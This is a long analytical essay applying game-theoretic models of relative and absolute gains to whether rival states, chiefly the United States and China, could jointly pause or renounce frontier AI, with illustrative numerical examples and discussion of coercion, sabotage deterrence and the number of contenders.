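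In the earlier example, a deal gives A 3 and B 5, and each would get 2 without it. In Grieco's account, A may refuse because it dislikes the gap. Suppose instead that A cares only about its own payoff, but the two states also split a territory worth 10 equally. After the deal, B can demand more of the territory and attack if A refuses. B's chance of winning rises by 10 percentage points for each unit of its lead, so a lead of 2 raises it from 50% to 70%.

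These numbers are illustrative and are not Powell's. The table shows what happens if A gives up just enough territory to avoid a war. The last column gives the value of Grieco's k that would make the deal worth the same to A if nobody could attack.

| B's cost of fighting | Value to B of attacking | Territory A keeps | A's total with the deal | A's total without it | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
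| 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

When fighting would reduce B's payoff by 3, A accepts the deal and keeps all its territory. When fighting would reduce B's payoff by only 0.5, A would gain 1 from the deal and then lose 1.5 in territory, so it refuses. B could promise not to use its new strength, but this would not help because nobody could enforce the promise. In the middle row, A expects to lose some territory but accepts anyway, because it gains more from the deal than it loses in land.

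A's preferences are the same in every row, although an observer who saw only A's choices might conclude that A had become much less envious as the cost of fighting rose. In this example, k is 1 minus half of B's cost of fighting, until that cost reaches 2 and k reaches zero. In this sense, Grieco's formula could be shorthand for a longer model.

Unlike a trade deal, B's research doesn't need A's consent. If B gains the same advantage by building a new technology itself, A can build the technology too, accept the loss, attack before B is ready, or persuade B to stop. Suppose each side would lose 0.5 by fighting. An immediate attack at even odds is then worth 4.5 to A, while waiting and giving up territory leaves it with 3.5, so A would rather attack. If both agreed to stop, A would keep its 5 without fighting. A would rather give up the territory than attack once each side would lose more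 than 1 by fighting.

### Patience does not prevent an attack

Repeated dealings sustain cooperation only if each side can punish the other later, which the victim of a successful attack may be unable to do. Caring more about the future also does not necessarily make an attack less attractive. In Powell's 1996 model, the winner keeps the territory and each state bears its cost of fighting in every later period. Giving the future more weight therefore raises the values of war and peace in the same proportion, so the condition f − c > q does not change.

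Patience makes war more attractive when the losses from war come only once but the gains last. Suppose that a war would cause B a one-time loss of 1 and raise its expected share of the territory by 0.2 in every period. If B values each period at 70% of the one before, the extra territory is worth about 0.67 in total, and B stays at peace. At 90%, the territory is worth 2, and B attacks. A forward-looking government is thus a safer partner when the other side can still punish it after it cheats, but not necessarily when it could settle the contest with one successful attack.

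### Grieco's objection

In the exchange Grieco and colleagues published in 1993, Grieco objected that Powell's model missed important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. One plausible source is bargaining power. A state can use a lead to get better terms on trade, technical standards or access to supplies, even if neither side would ever consider war.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, which Powell extended by adding the option to attack, shows how this can happen. Two players make alternating offers to divide a pie, and neither can use force. If each round of delay reduces the value of the pie by 10% for the player who makes the first offer and by 20% for the other, the first player gets about 71% of the pie. If delay reduced the value by 10% for both, the first player would get about 53%. A country that loses less by waiting therefore has an advantage, and it may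 lose less because it gained more from an earlier deal. Such leverage could help explain why American officials worried about Japan's gains in the 1980s, even though Japan was an ally.

Uncertainty about the future may also give A a reason to refuse the deal. Suppose that A does not know whether fighting will cost B 3 or only 0.5 by the time B can use its gains. The deal is worth 8 to A in the first case and 6.5 in the second, compared with 7 for refusing. A should refuse if it thinks the lower cost is more than two-thirds likely. A might therefore refuse even though B is friendly today and would find a war expensive.

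Both candidates support Grieco's complaint that force is not the only reason to fear a rival's gains. But neither requires a state to dislike the gap for its own sake, so they can be added to Powell's approach as further constraints. Looking for constraints is useful in practice because people can sometimes change them. Negotiators can do little about a rival's simple desire to be ahead, but they can respond to its fear of a surprise attack by offering inspections or building defences.

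A preference for being ahead may remain even without a threat of force. In Mutz and Kim's study, respondents who favoured hierarchy between groups preferred a trading partner to lose, and the threat of war does not explain that result. Powell's approach seems more useful for predicting when governments will worry more or less about a rival's gains than for proving that they have no preference for being ahead.

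### Paying for arms without fighting

States that avoid war may still spend heavily to prepare for it. Suppose that A and B divide something worth 10 in proportion to their arms, and never fight because both can see how their arms compare. If each chooses the spending that is best for it given what the other spends, each spends 2.5. Each gets 5 and has 2.5 left after paying for its arms, so together they spend half the value of what they are dividing on arms.

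An agreement to limit arms would help both states, but a deeper cut makes cheating more tempting. In the table, the cheating state is assumed to choose its most profitable level of spending while the other keeps to the limit.

| Limit on each state's arms | Each state's payoff if both comply | Payoff to a cheat | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (no real limit) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.68 | 0.68 |
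| 0.1 | 4.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 |

Cutting arms from 1 to 0.1 saves each state only another 0.9 but more than quadruples the gain from cheating. When both sides have almost nothing, even a small secret force is decisive. Two states that renounce a technology may therefore be safer if each keeps some capability, or some other means of defence, than if both give up everything. Mutual renunciation of frontier AI would leave existing systems in place, which might at first limit how much a state could gain by cheating, depending on how far new systems surpassed the old ones.

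The example also qualifies the result that a larger positional component doesn't reduce what states lose by stopping together. That result treats the cost of development as fixed. If states choose how much to spend, they spend more when arms have more effect. If each state's share depended on the square root of its arms, an advantage in arms would bring less, so each state would spend only 1.25, and a joint stop could save it at most 1.25 instead of 2.5. A technology that is good for taking things from a rival therefore makes renunciation harder to sustain, but also more valuable, because the race is more expensive.

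### What this predicts about a renounced technology

If force is the main reason to fear falling behind, a technology's positional component depends on whether a state can use its advantage forcibly before the rival catches up, and with consequences it would accept. A technology that is hard to copy may still have a small positional component. For instance, one country could keep a new vaccine secret for years without the vaccine helping it to seize anything.

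How long the lead must last depends on what the leader wants. Suppose it can extract payments worth 1 a year by threatening its rival, and making the threat believable costs 4. If the rival stops paying once it catches up, the lead must last more than four years for the threat to be profitable. But if the leader can seize an island and fortify it, the lead has to last only long enough for the invasion, because the leader will still hold the island after its rival has matched the technology. ChinaTalk estimates that American AI companies have a commercial lead of six or seven months, which would be too short to profit from the threat but might be long enough to seize the island.

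Whether the losses from fighting are acceptable matters as much as the time. In the example of the shared territory, B gains by force only if its extra chance of winning is worth more than those losses. If the losses are 3, a lead of 3 or less is useless to B, because each unit of lead adds only 10 percentage points to its chance of winning a territory worth 10. A lead of 4 is worth 1 to B, and a lead of 5 is worth 2. The formula for V gives every unit of lead the same value, so it would exaggerate what small leads are worth and would not show the point at which a lead becomes dangerous.

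If a rival would suffer heavy losses by going to war, a state could therefore stop alone for some time without losing territory, although it might still lose bargaining power. Each further advance would matter far more once the rival neared the point where it would gain from attacking. Neither government would know exactly where that point was, so a cautious one might refuse to stop alone long before its rival could gain from a war.

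## Whether a lead in AI would give power to coerce

Stopping alone is most dangerous if a rival could use its lead in AI to coerce the state that stopped. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could give a state two degrees of coercive power. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, and its rivals would be at its mercy.

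Other writers call the second a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the case for expecting one: advanced AI would produce new weapons, and beyond some point the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. It quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI systems rapidly improved their successors.

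Whether a lead of months is enough to coerce a rival depends on how much technology advances in that time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. That is a large advantage, but the United States has been much further ahead of North Korea for decades and still can't safely invade it.

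Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single level of AI would let the first state to reach it dominate the rest. If capability rises in many small steps, the size of the gap matters more than who is first, because a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

A lead in AI might turn into coercive power in four main ways. The table's entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured how large a lead any of the four would require.

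| Route | Lead needed | What the leader might gain | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Possibly weeks, if the rival's defences are weak | Disruption, or an opening for another attack | Isolated networks, backups, better defence |
| Striking nuclear forces | Very large, and long enough to build and deploy the means | Freedom from retaliation | Hidden forces, decoys, no realistic test |
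| Military production and autonomy | Probably years | Territory, mostly from states without nuclear weapons | Factories, procurement, imitation |
| Faster growth | Several years or more | Bargaining power and larger forces | Slow adoption, diffusion, nuclear deterrence |

### Cyber operations

An attack on computer networks needs no new factories, so a state could use its lead even if its rival would soon catch up. But the lead would have to be large enough for the state's AI to find vulnerabilities in the rival's systems faster than the defenders could fix them.

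But the effects may not last. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon notes that disabling a country's nuclear communications would disarm it only temporarily. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Cyber operations are also awkward to threaten, because a threat would prompt the rival to look for the intrusion.

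Governments can keep vital systems off outside networks and maintain backup communications. If both sides have similar AI, it can also help each find and remove the other's intrusions. Fearon worries more about an unequal contest, in which one state could clear its own networks while disabling its rival's military communications. That state might have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least at first.

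He suggests that doubt about hidden intrusions could make both sides slightly more cautious, since neither could be sure its weapons would work. Rendall and colleagues describe a more dangerous possibility, in which a government enters a confrontation without knowing that its systems are already compromised. If it does not suspect an intrusion, it does not have this reason to be cautious.

There is little evidence so far that cyber operations can subdue a country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that few cyberattacks have had very large effects, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. But the study they cite dates from 2022, so it provides little evidence about what newer AI systems could add.

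### Finding and striking nuclear forces

A strategic monopoly over a nuclear power would require either destroying nearly all its weapons before it could fire them or stopping nearly all of them afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers or make effective missile defence possible.

Partial success would not be enough. If failures were independent, an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% for each weapon, the chance would rise to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation.

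Fearon argues that no attacker could be confident of figures like these. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation that nobody could realistically test. The defender could add decoys, move its forces unpredictably and use delivery methods that a missile shield would not stop. He thinks this holds even for an attacker with superintelligence, because a better computer can't supply information it doesn't have.

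*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 to justify a strike when π is 50%, about 12 when π is 90%, and only about 2 when π is 99%. Better targeting could therefore make a strike much more tempting long before it was certain to succeed.

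The same paper contrasts this with a race to artificial general intelligence, which it assumes would let the winner dominate the loser completely, so that nobody could retaliate. That assumption is the point in dispute. If Fearon is right, a state that lost the race would keep its nuclear deterrent, and its rival would still have to take D into account.

The defender's countermeasures also take time. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the first of a new class of American nuclear missile submarines, begun in 2020, should be ready in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, an adversary might find and exploit a weakness well before a replacement was ready. But the adversary would also have to build something, and the defender could introduce decoys or changes in routine much faster than new submarines.

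Fearon's case against a reliable disarming strike seems strong. But he accepts that AI could weaken existing deterrents during the transition and that efforts to restore them could be dangerous. Neither side has direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 about how well AI could find hidden nuclear forces. Any government that had such evidence would probably keep it secret.

Nuclear weapons don't protect everything a state values. Fearon thinks a threat to fire them is credible when a government is fighting for its survival, but less so in a dispute over marginal territory. In such a dispute, the outcome depends partly on which side is willing to take the greater risk. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally lacks even this limited protection.

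### Military production and autonomy

Better AI could design weapons, guide drones and help factories produce both. Early users of new weapons have gained from them before. Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine, whose drones have slowed Russian advances. Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian airfields also showed that drones could strike deep inside a nuclear power's territory. But none of these cases involved a large lead in frontier AI, and Ukraine's successes did not force Russia to give up the war.

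A new weapon design adds to military strength only after engineers set up a production line, officials buy the weapon, and soldiers learn to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, in which case slow progress in robotics would limit what better software could do.

Slow procurement delays the follower as well as the leader, so it does not by itself erase a lead. Suppose the leader can design a weapon seven months before its rival, and each then needs 36 months to produce it. The leader will still have the weapon to itself for seven months. But if the rival can produce it in 28 months, the rival will have it a month before the leader. A long delay also gives the rival time to learn about the weapon and prepare a defence.

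Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. He makes an exception for some limited goals. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A short lead might be enough for this, as in the earlier example of the fortified island.

In 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts are evidence that the department wants to use the companies' AI systems, but not that those systems have yet given it new power over another country.

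### Faster growth

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could turn capital into labour, so a country's economic power would depend on how capable its AI systems were and how many advanced chips it had to run them. A richer country could buy more weapons, offer larger rewards to allies and endure trade sanctions for longer.

It would usually take years to gain much through faster economic growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 10%, the second will be twice the size of the first after about ten and a half years. If the second grew by 30% a year, which no large economy has sustained, it would take about three years. Meanwhile, the slower country could buy or copy some of the same technology.

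More than half the participants in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI coding agents already do important work in AI engineering, which might be an early stage of such an acceleration. But faster software development does not by itself mean faster national growth, and sceptics reply that good ideas still have to go through procurement and production.

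Even a very rich state might be unable to coerce a much poorer one on matters of survival. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet, as Fearon observes, the United States has failed to make it abandon its nuclear weapons. Wealth would be more useful in disputes over trade or technical standards, where a nuclear threat would not be believable.

### How a leader could lose its lead

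A rival may not need to repeat the leader's research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, so a rival could steal a finished model. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs.

Stealing the leader's model would not always let a rival catch up. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the importance of chips, a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. The leader might also use its AI to improve its security, or to develop new systems faster than anyone could steal them.

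Very rapid progress could help the leader get too far ahead for its rivals to catch up, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would also make loss of control more likely. A government can't use an AI system to coerce another country if it can't control the system. A leader that slowed down to avoid this danger would give its rivals time to catch up.

These arguments make a lasting strategic monopoly over a nuclear power look unlikely, though not impossible. They are less reassuring for weaker states and for disputes in which nuclear threats are not credible. In those cases, much of the value of a lead in AI could still come from being ahead of rivals.

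### Fear of coercion

A government has to decide how to respond to a rival's lead before it knows what the rival can do with it. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that the rival will end its independence, a loss that it values at 100. The expected loss from waiting is 5, so if sabotage would prevent this outcome at a loss of only 3, the government would conclude that it gains by acting, even if the rival were in fact harmless.

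AI makes this kind of error likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of their abilities are often wrong. Two governments could both think they were ahead, or both think they were about to fall fatally behind. Fear of a first strike can make states quick to use force in a crisis even if no such strike could succeed.

Foreign governments may also credit a state with power that belongs to a company. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI developer, as an extension of American power.

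Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect similar fears to lead states to sabotage threatening AI projects, first with covert operations and, as a last resort, with attacks on data centres. If every state expected this response, perhaps none would dare to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

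The threat of sabotage could keep states from racing without any agreement, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deterrence would be temporary and possibly unstable. Sabotage would not stop improvements in algorithms and hardware, which might eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If companies learned to resist cyberattacks, missiles might be the only remaining means of sabotage, and a government could fire them at a data centre because of a false report.

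A state that fears a rival's lead will not always attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, suggests that China might let the United States develop the technology first and then try to use it better. In that case, China would have more reason to spy on American laboratories than to destroy them.

### Promising not to use a lead

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. The restraint they describe concerns how a state uses powerful AI and would not require the state to stop developing it.

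To be believable, a country's promise would have to bind it even after it had become far more powerful. A fine that seems enormous now could be trivial after years of rapid growth, and a country that dominated the others might not care what they thought of it. Its aims could also change, after an election or because its leaders found the new power tempting.

In Patell and Guest's simplest model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the loss from breaking it is at least as large as the value of domination. If domination is worth 50 and breaking the promise loses the state 10 in reputation, it still gains 40 by breaking it. Giving up 10 in advance to show good faith would not help either, because an aggressive state would accept that loss to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, and would then be free to dominate its rival.

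Patell and Guest see more promise in a cost that the state recovers only if it behaves. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. It is unclear how many chips would be enough. The United States might also capture the chips in the same attack, although striking two targets at once would be harder.

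Another option is to make domination technically difficult. Developers could try to build AI systems that refused to help with it, or weapons that worked only in response to an attack. The authors find serious problems with both:

- Users can often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent.
- Rivals would have to check the known systems and also be sure that there were no secret ones.
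- A technology that AI had helped to invent could remain dangerous without the AI.
- A restricted system might help to build an unrestricted successor.
- Either side might deceive the sensors that told a weapon whether an attack had begun.

Milder measures are available now. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these would suffice, but think several together might. Some could backfire, because new rules for AI weapons might suggest that the US government expected to have such weapons soon.

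Reassuring the rival is easier if it is uncertain to begin with. Suppose it rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of a preventive war at 30. It will then attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 30%. Suppose it also assigns a 70% chance to each of three steps, namely that AI can bring such power, that the United States will get there first, and that Washington would then use the power against it. The combined chance is about 34%, so it attacks. If American promises lower only the last figure, to 60%, the combined chance falls to about 29%, and it does not attack.

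These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an imperfect promise could prevent a war. The promise would do less to persuade the rival to accept a lasting American lead, because a 29% chance of being dominated is still a strong reason to keep racing.

### The winner's advantage and a joint pause

Roussel and colleagues' model of a race to superintelligence shows how much reducing the winner's advantage helps rivals to pause together. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. W reflects hostility, spillovers and how quickly victory brings military superiority. The loser gets nothing when W is 1 and 0.3 when W is 0.7. The harm from a loss of control, C, is measured in the same units and falls on both states.

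In the model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. This figure is based on surveys in which typical forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% but forecasts of wider disasters are higher. When both states make the same choice, the capability gap between them determines each state's chance of winning, which is 50% if there is no gap. In the version of the model with little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance to about 82%.

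Suppose C = 1, so a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If W is 1, each of two equal states gets 0.5 from pausing together but 0.57 from racing alone, so each is tempted to break the pause. If W is 0.7, pausing together is worth 0.65 and racing alone about 0.63, so both keep to the pause.

The model has four possible situations. Three of them can arise between equal states, and the paper's formulas give the following ranges.

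| Situation | What the states do | C when W = 1 | C when W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 |

Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 therefore halves the harm from a catastrophe (C) at which a joint pause becomes stable. It also lowers the level of harm at which each state would pause without needing to trust the other. If W fell below about 0.39, two equal states would keep a joint pause even if C were zero, because a catastrophe would still deprive the winner of its prize.

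In the remaining situation, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which requires a large gap between them. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, Subversion occurs when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7 with W at 1, and between about 0.4 and 2.3 with W at 0.7. Above those ranges both states pause, so a smaller winner's advantage again lowers the C needed for a mutual pause.

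The results depend on the assumed risk. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, two equal states would need a C of at least 2.9 to sustain a joint pause with W at 1, or at least 1.8 with W at 0.7. All these figures apply only to a pause, not to a permanent renunciation.

Nobody knows the true value of W. Fearon's argument suggests that it is lower between two nuclear powers than between a nuclear power and a non-nuclear state. But Roussel and colleagues stress that governments act on what they perceive. In the example with C = 1, a government that believed W was 1 would break the pause even if the true value were 0.7 and breaking the pause left the government worse off.

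## How the number of contenders changes the concern

Most of the examples so far involve two states, the number at which relative gains obstruct a deal most. Snidal argued in 1991 that the obstacle shrinks as the number of competitors grows. That is encouraging for trade agreements, but extra competitors make matters worse for an agreement to stop building something.

### Two partners among many

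Suppose that each of n states cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of the others. Two of them, A and B, make a deal that brings each a gain of g, and nobody else gains anything. The other n − 1 states, seen from A's side, have gained g between them, which is an average of g/(n − 1). A's relative gain is therefore

g − g/(n − 1) = g(1 − 1/(n − 1))

With two states, A's relative gain is zero, so A has no reason to make the deal however large g is. With three states it is g/2, and with ten it is about 0.89g. The partners stay level with each other and move ahead of everybody else. This illustration is much simpler than a full model of cooperation.

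Extra states also make A more tolerant of unequal deals. In the earlier example of Grieco's formula, a deal raised A's payoff from 2 to 3 and B's from 2 to 5, and A refused once its k exceeded 0.5. If a third state stays at 2, and A compares itself with the average of the other two, A refuses only once k exceeds 2. If two states stay at 2, the average is 3, the same as A's payoff, so A accepts at any value of k.

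The partners in a deal gain relative to the states outside it. In a world of three states, the one left out falls g behind both partners, so it has a strong reason to join the deal or find one of its own. Once every state has joined on equal terms, all relative gains return to zero.

Snidal also held that a concern with relative gains matters much less if the states' absolute gains do not already form a prisoner's dilemma. With two states, whether that is true depends on the payoffs. In the earlier trust dilemma, a k of about 0.29 was enough to make A prefer cheating to a joint stop. Bystanders also raise this threshold, to 0.8 with one, 2 with two and 8 with three. With four or more, A keeps the agreement at any k. Cheating hurts B badly but also hurts A a little, so A gains on B but falls behind the bystanders. The calculation assumes that A's cheating does not affect the bystanders, which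 would be false in a race whose winner could dominate all of them.

### The same sum for restraint

Now let A and B each give up g while the others carry on. The formula is the same with the sign reversed, so each partner loses

g(1 − 1/(n − 1))

against the average. With two states the loss is zero. With three it is g/2, and with ten it is 0.89g, almost as much as if A had stopped alone. This reversal is an extension of the argument and is not Snidal's.

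A related objection appears in *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. The applicant wrote that Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states, and that its conclusions are wrong for public goods when many states care about both relative and absolute gains. A public good is one that benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. The claim rests on the applicant's master's dissertation, so it carries little authority, but the reversed formula shows how it could be right. If two states give up frontier AI to lower the risk of a global catastrophe, every outsider shares the safety without bearing the loss.

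The formula for V can show how much this matters for frontier AI. With n contenders, let p apply to the gap between a state's capability and the average of the others', and let s apply to that average. A state that stops lowers its own V by (a + p)x, whatever the others do. Each partner that also stops raises that state's V by (p − s)x/(n − 1). In the earlier example, where x and a were 1, s was 0.5 and p was 4, stopping lowers a state's V by 5. Each partner that stops raises it by 3.5 with two contenders, 1.75 with three and 0.39 with ten.

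The next table adds the savings and the danger from that example. Each state that stops saves 0.7 in development costs. If every contender continues, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 1.5, and each contender's programme is assumed to contribute equally to it.

| Contenders | Benefits each partner forgoes if two stop | Net result for each if two stop | Net result for each if all stop |
|---|---|---|---|
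| 2 | 1.5 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 3.25 | −1.55 | +0.7 |
| 5 | 4.13 | −2.83 | +0.7 |
| 10 | 4.61 | −3.61 | +0.7 |

If two contenders agree to stop, both are better off when they are the only contenders, but clearly worse off when a third stays outside the agreement. If all contenders stop, the benefit is the same however many there are, although a larger group is presumably harder to assemble.

A single holdout does less damage in a large group, at least on this measure. If four of five contenders stop, each of the four is 0.48 worse off, but if nine of ten stop, each of the nine is 0.16 better off. Requiring every contender to take part may therefore be slightly too strict.

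But that result depends entirely on averaging across rivals. A government that had fallen far behind one hostile rival would take little comfort from being level with eight other countries. If it compared itself with its most capable rival instead, one holdout would reduce its position by the full 4, and the agreement among nine would leave it 3.39 worse off. The temptation to be the holdout also doesn't shrink as the number of contenders grows, because a state that continues after the rest have stopped gains 5 in benefits whether it has one rival or nine.

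### Rivals that matter more than others

In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected to the assumptions behind Snidal's model. The simple formula assumes that all states are the same size and that each worries equally about all the others, and both assumptions look vulnerable. The United States worries less about Canada's progress in AI than about China's.

To allow for this, we can let a state put more weight on some rivals than on others. Suppose there are ten contenders, and nine-tenths of one state's concern is about a single rival. If the two make a deal that brings each a gain of g, the first state's relative gain is only 0.1g, compared with 0.89g under equal weights. Two states that mainly fear each other are therefore in much the same position as they would be without the other eight, and Grieco's worry about unequal gains still mostly applies.

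Unequal threats favour restraint. If the same two states both stop, the first recovers nine-tenths of the position it would have lost by stopping alone. Its remaining positional loss is 0.4, compared with 3.56 if it feared all nine rivals equally. Its partner may recover less. If half of the partner's concern is about the first state and half is about neighbours who continue, the partner still loses 2. It might then insist that those neighbours stop as well, which is how chains of conditional restraint begin.

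In his exchange with Grieco and Powell, Snidal offered a further proof meant to show that his central result did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco. Even if the proof succeeds, the effect of relative gains may fade only slowly as states are added, and the weights above show that adding a state nobody fears may change little. Snidal's original article had already allowed that relative gains could still shape how states cooperate if a few states dominate international politics, as a few seem to dominate frontier AI.

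### Where new states come from

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the result on different grounds, arguing that it rested on two inaccurate implicit assumptions. The first is that states compare the sizes of their gains, when in his view they compare percentages. The second is that extra states are simply added to the existing ones, when in the world he was describing, the number of states rises because an existing state breaks up.

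An example, which is not Mosher's, shows why the two changes matter together. Suppose A and B each have an economy of 100, and B splits into two halves of 50. A makes a deal with one half that brings each partner 10. Measured in amounts, A has gained 10 and the other two have gained an average of 5, so A is ahead. Measured in percentages, A has grown by 10%, its partner by 20% and the third state not at all. The average for the others is also 10%, so A has made no relative gain. The number of states has risen from two to three without making A more willing to cooperate. If a third country of 100 had been added instead, and A had made the same deal with an undivided B, A would have been 5 percentage points ahead of the average.

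Mosher concluded that concern about relative gains can, under many conditions, still inhibit cooperation as the number of states increases. He used this conclusion to make predictions about the break-up of the Soviet Union and the merging of states in the European Union.

The point about percentages could apply to AI, since a given advance means more to a country with a small programme than to one with a large programme. The point about break-up fits AI less well, because new contenders are more likely to come from countries catching up than from countries breaking up. Merging could even increase the number of contenders. If several European governments, none of them able to reach the frontier alone, pooled their money and computers, they might together become a contender.

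### A third party and the risk of war

More states can also make force more likely. In Powell's two-state model, bargaining never breaks down if each state knows the other's payoffs. Gallop (2017), in *More dangerous than dyads*, argues that such conclusions depend on there being exactly two parties. He finds that war can be an equilibrium in a three-player bargaining game even when the players have no hidden information and can make credible promises.

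A cruder example suggests how this could happen. Suppose three states share a territory worth 1, any two of them can seize all of it from the third, and fighting reduces each attacker's payoff by 0.1. However they divide the territory, some pair will hold two-thirds of it or less, and that pair would have 0.8 after its losses if it attacked the third state. The third state could give one of the attackers some land to prevent this, but then it and the other attacker would together hold less than before and have reason to attack. Two equally strong states with the same losses from fighting would keep the peace by taking half each.

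Under a partial agreement on AI, two states that have stopped might share an interest in sabotaging a third that continues. Together they might succeed at sabotage that neither would have tried alone, and the third state, expecting this, would have a reason to hide its work or strike first. Snidal's result is about how states value gains, so it gives no reason to discount this danger. With more contenders, each rival might seem less threatening by itself, yet the risk of war might be higher.

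### Counting contenders in late 2026

Anyone using these results must first decide whom to count. The wider literature on cooperation held that agreements are easier among few states, but Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, wrote that it was unclear whether this meant few potential cooperators, few negotiators or few states that eventually agree. For mutual renunciation, the relevant group is the contenders, whether or not they negotiate.

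The narrowest count includes two contenders, the United States and China. ChinaTalk estimates that China trails by six or seven months, which puts it well within reach of the frontier. An opinion article in The Brussels Times, written after Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, says that China seems to be narrowing the gap in advanced models but does not measure that gap.

The article reports that American models handled about 30% of the tokens, or pieces of text, passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, down from around 70% a year earlier. Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax had meanwhile filled the cheaper parts of the market.

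That fall is striking, but it reflects price more than who is ahead. DeepSeek's V4 Flash charges $0.14 for a million tokens of input and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 charges $5, about 36 times as much. A developer with a simple task will choose the cheaper model even if it is much less capable. The figures also cover only one intermediary's traffic, and the article says that American laboratories still dominate the expensive end of the market. It would be a mistake for a government to read the fall as a loss of the frontier, though American companies counting on the revenue have reason to worry.

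The article places Europe in an "N-2" group of large economies that are far behind the two leaders in both models and computing power. The gap in computing power is probably harder to close, because a government can download a published model in an afternoon but needs data centres, advanced chips and a great deal of electricity to train a better one.

Electricity may also change the balance between the two leaders. China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, according to the article, and local opposition in America blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These figures bear on how fast each country can expand, not on how much computing power it has now, and a country with plenty of electricity may still lack chips.

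European governments have been more willing than the two leading countries to accept restraint. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed slowing the pace of AI. Eight member states have backed a call at the United Nations for control of frontier models. Their support may help an agreement politically, but it does almost nothing to reduce the positional loss of a country that stops, because the rival whose progress would cause that loss is outside Europe.

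### Open models and the length of the stop

The number of contenders would not stay at two through a long stop. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough computers can run the model and train it further. China is promoting these open models abroad, and in July 2026 it helped to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body focused on open models and on poorer countries. Most governments that adopt the models will be users of AI rather than contenders, but a few could build on them to become contenders.

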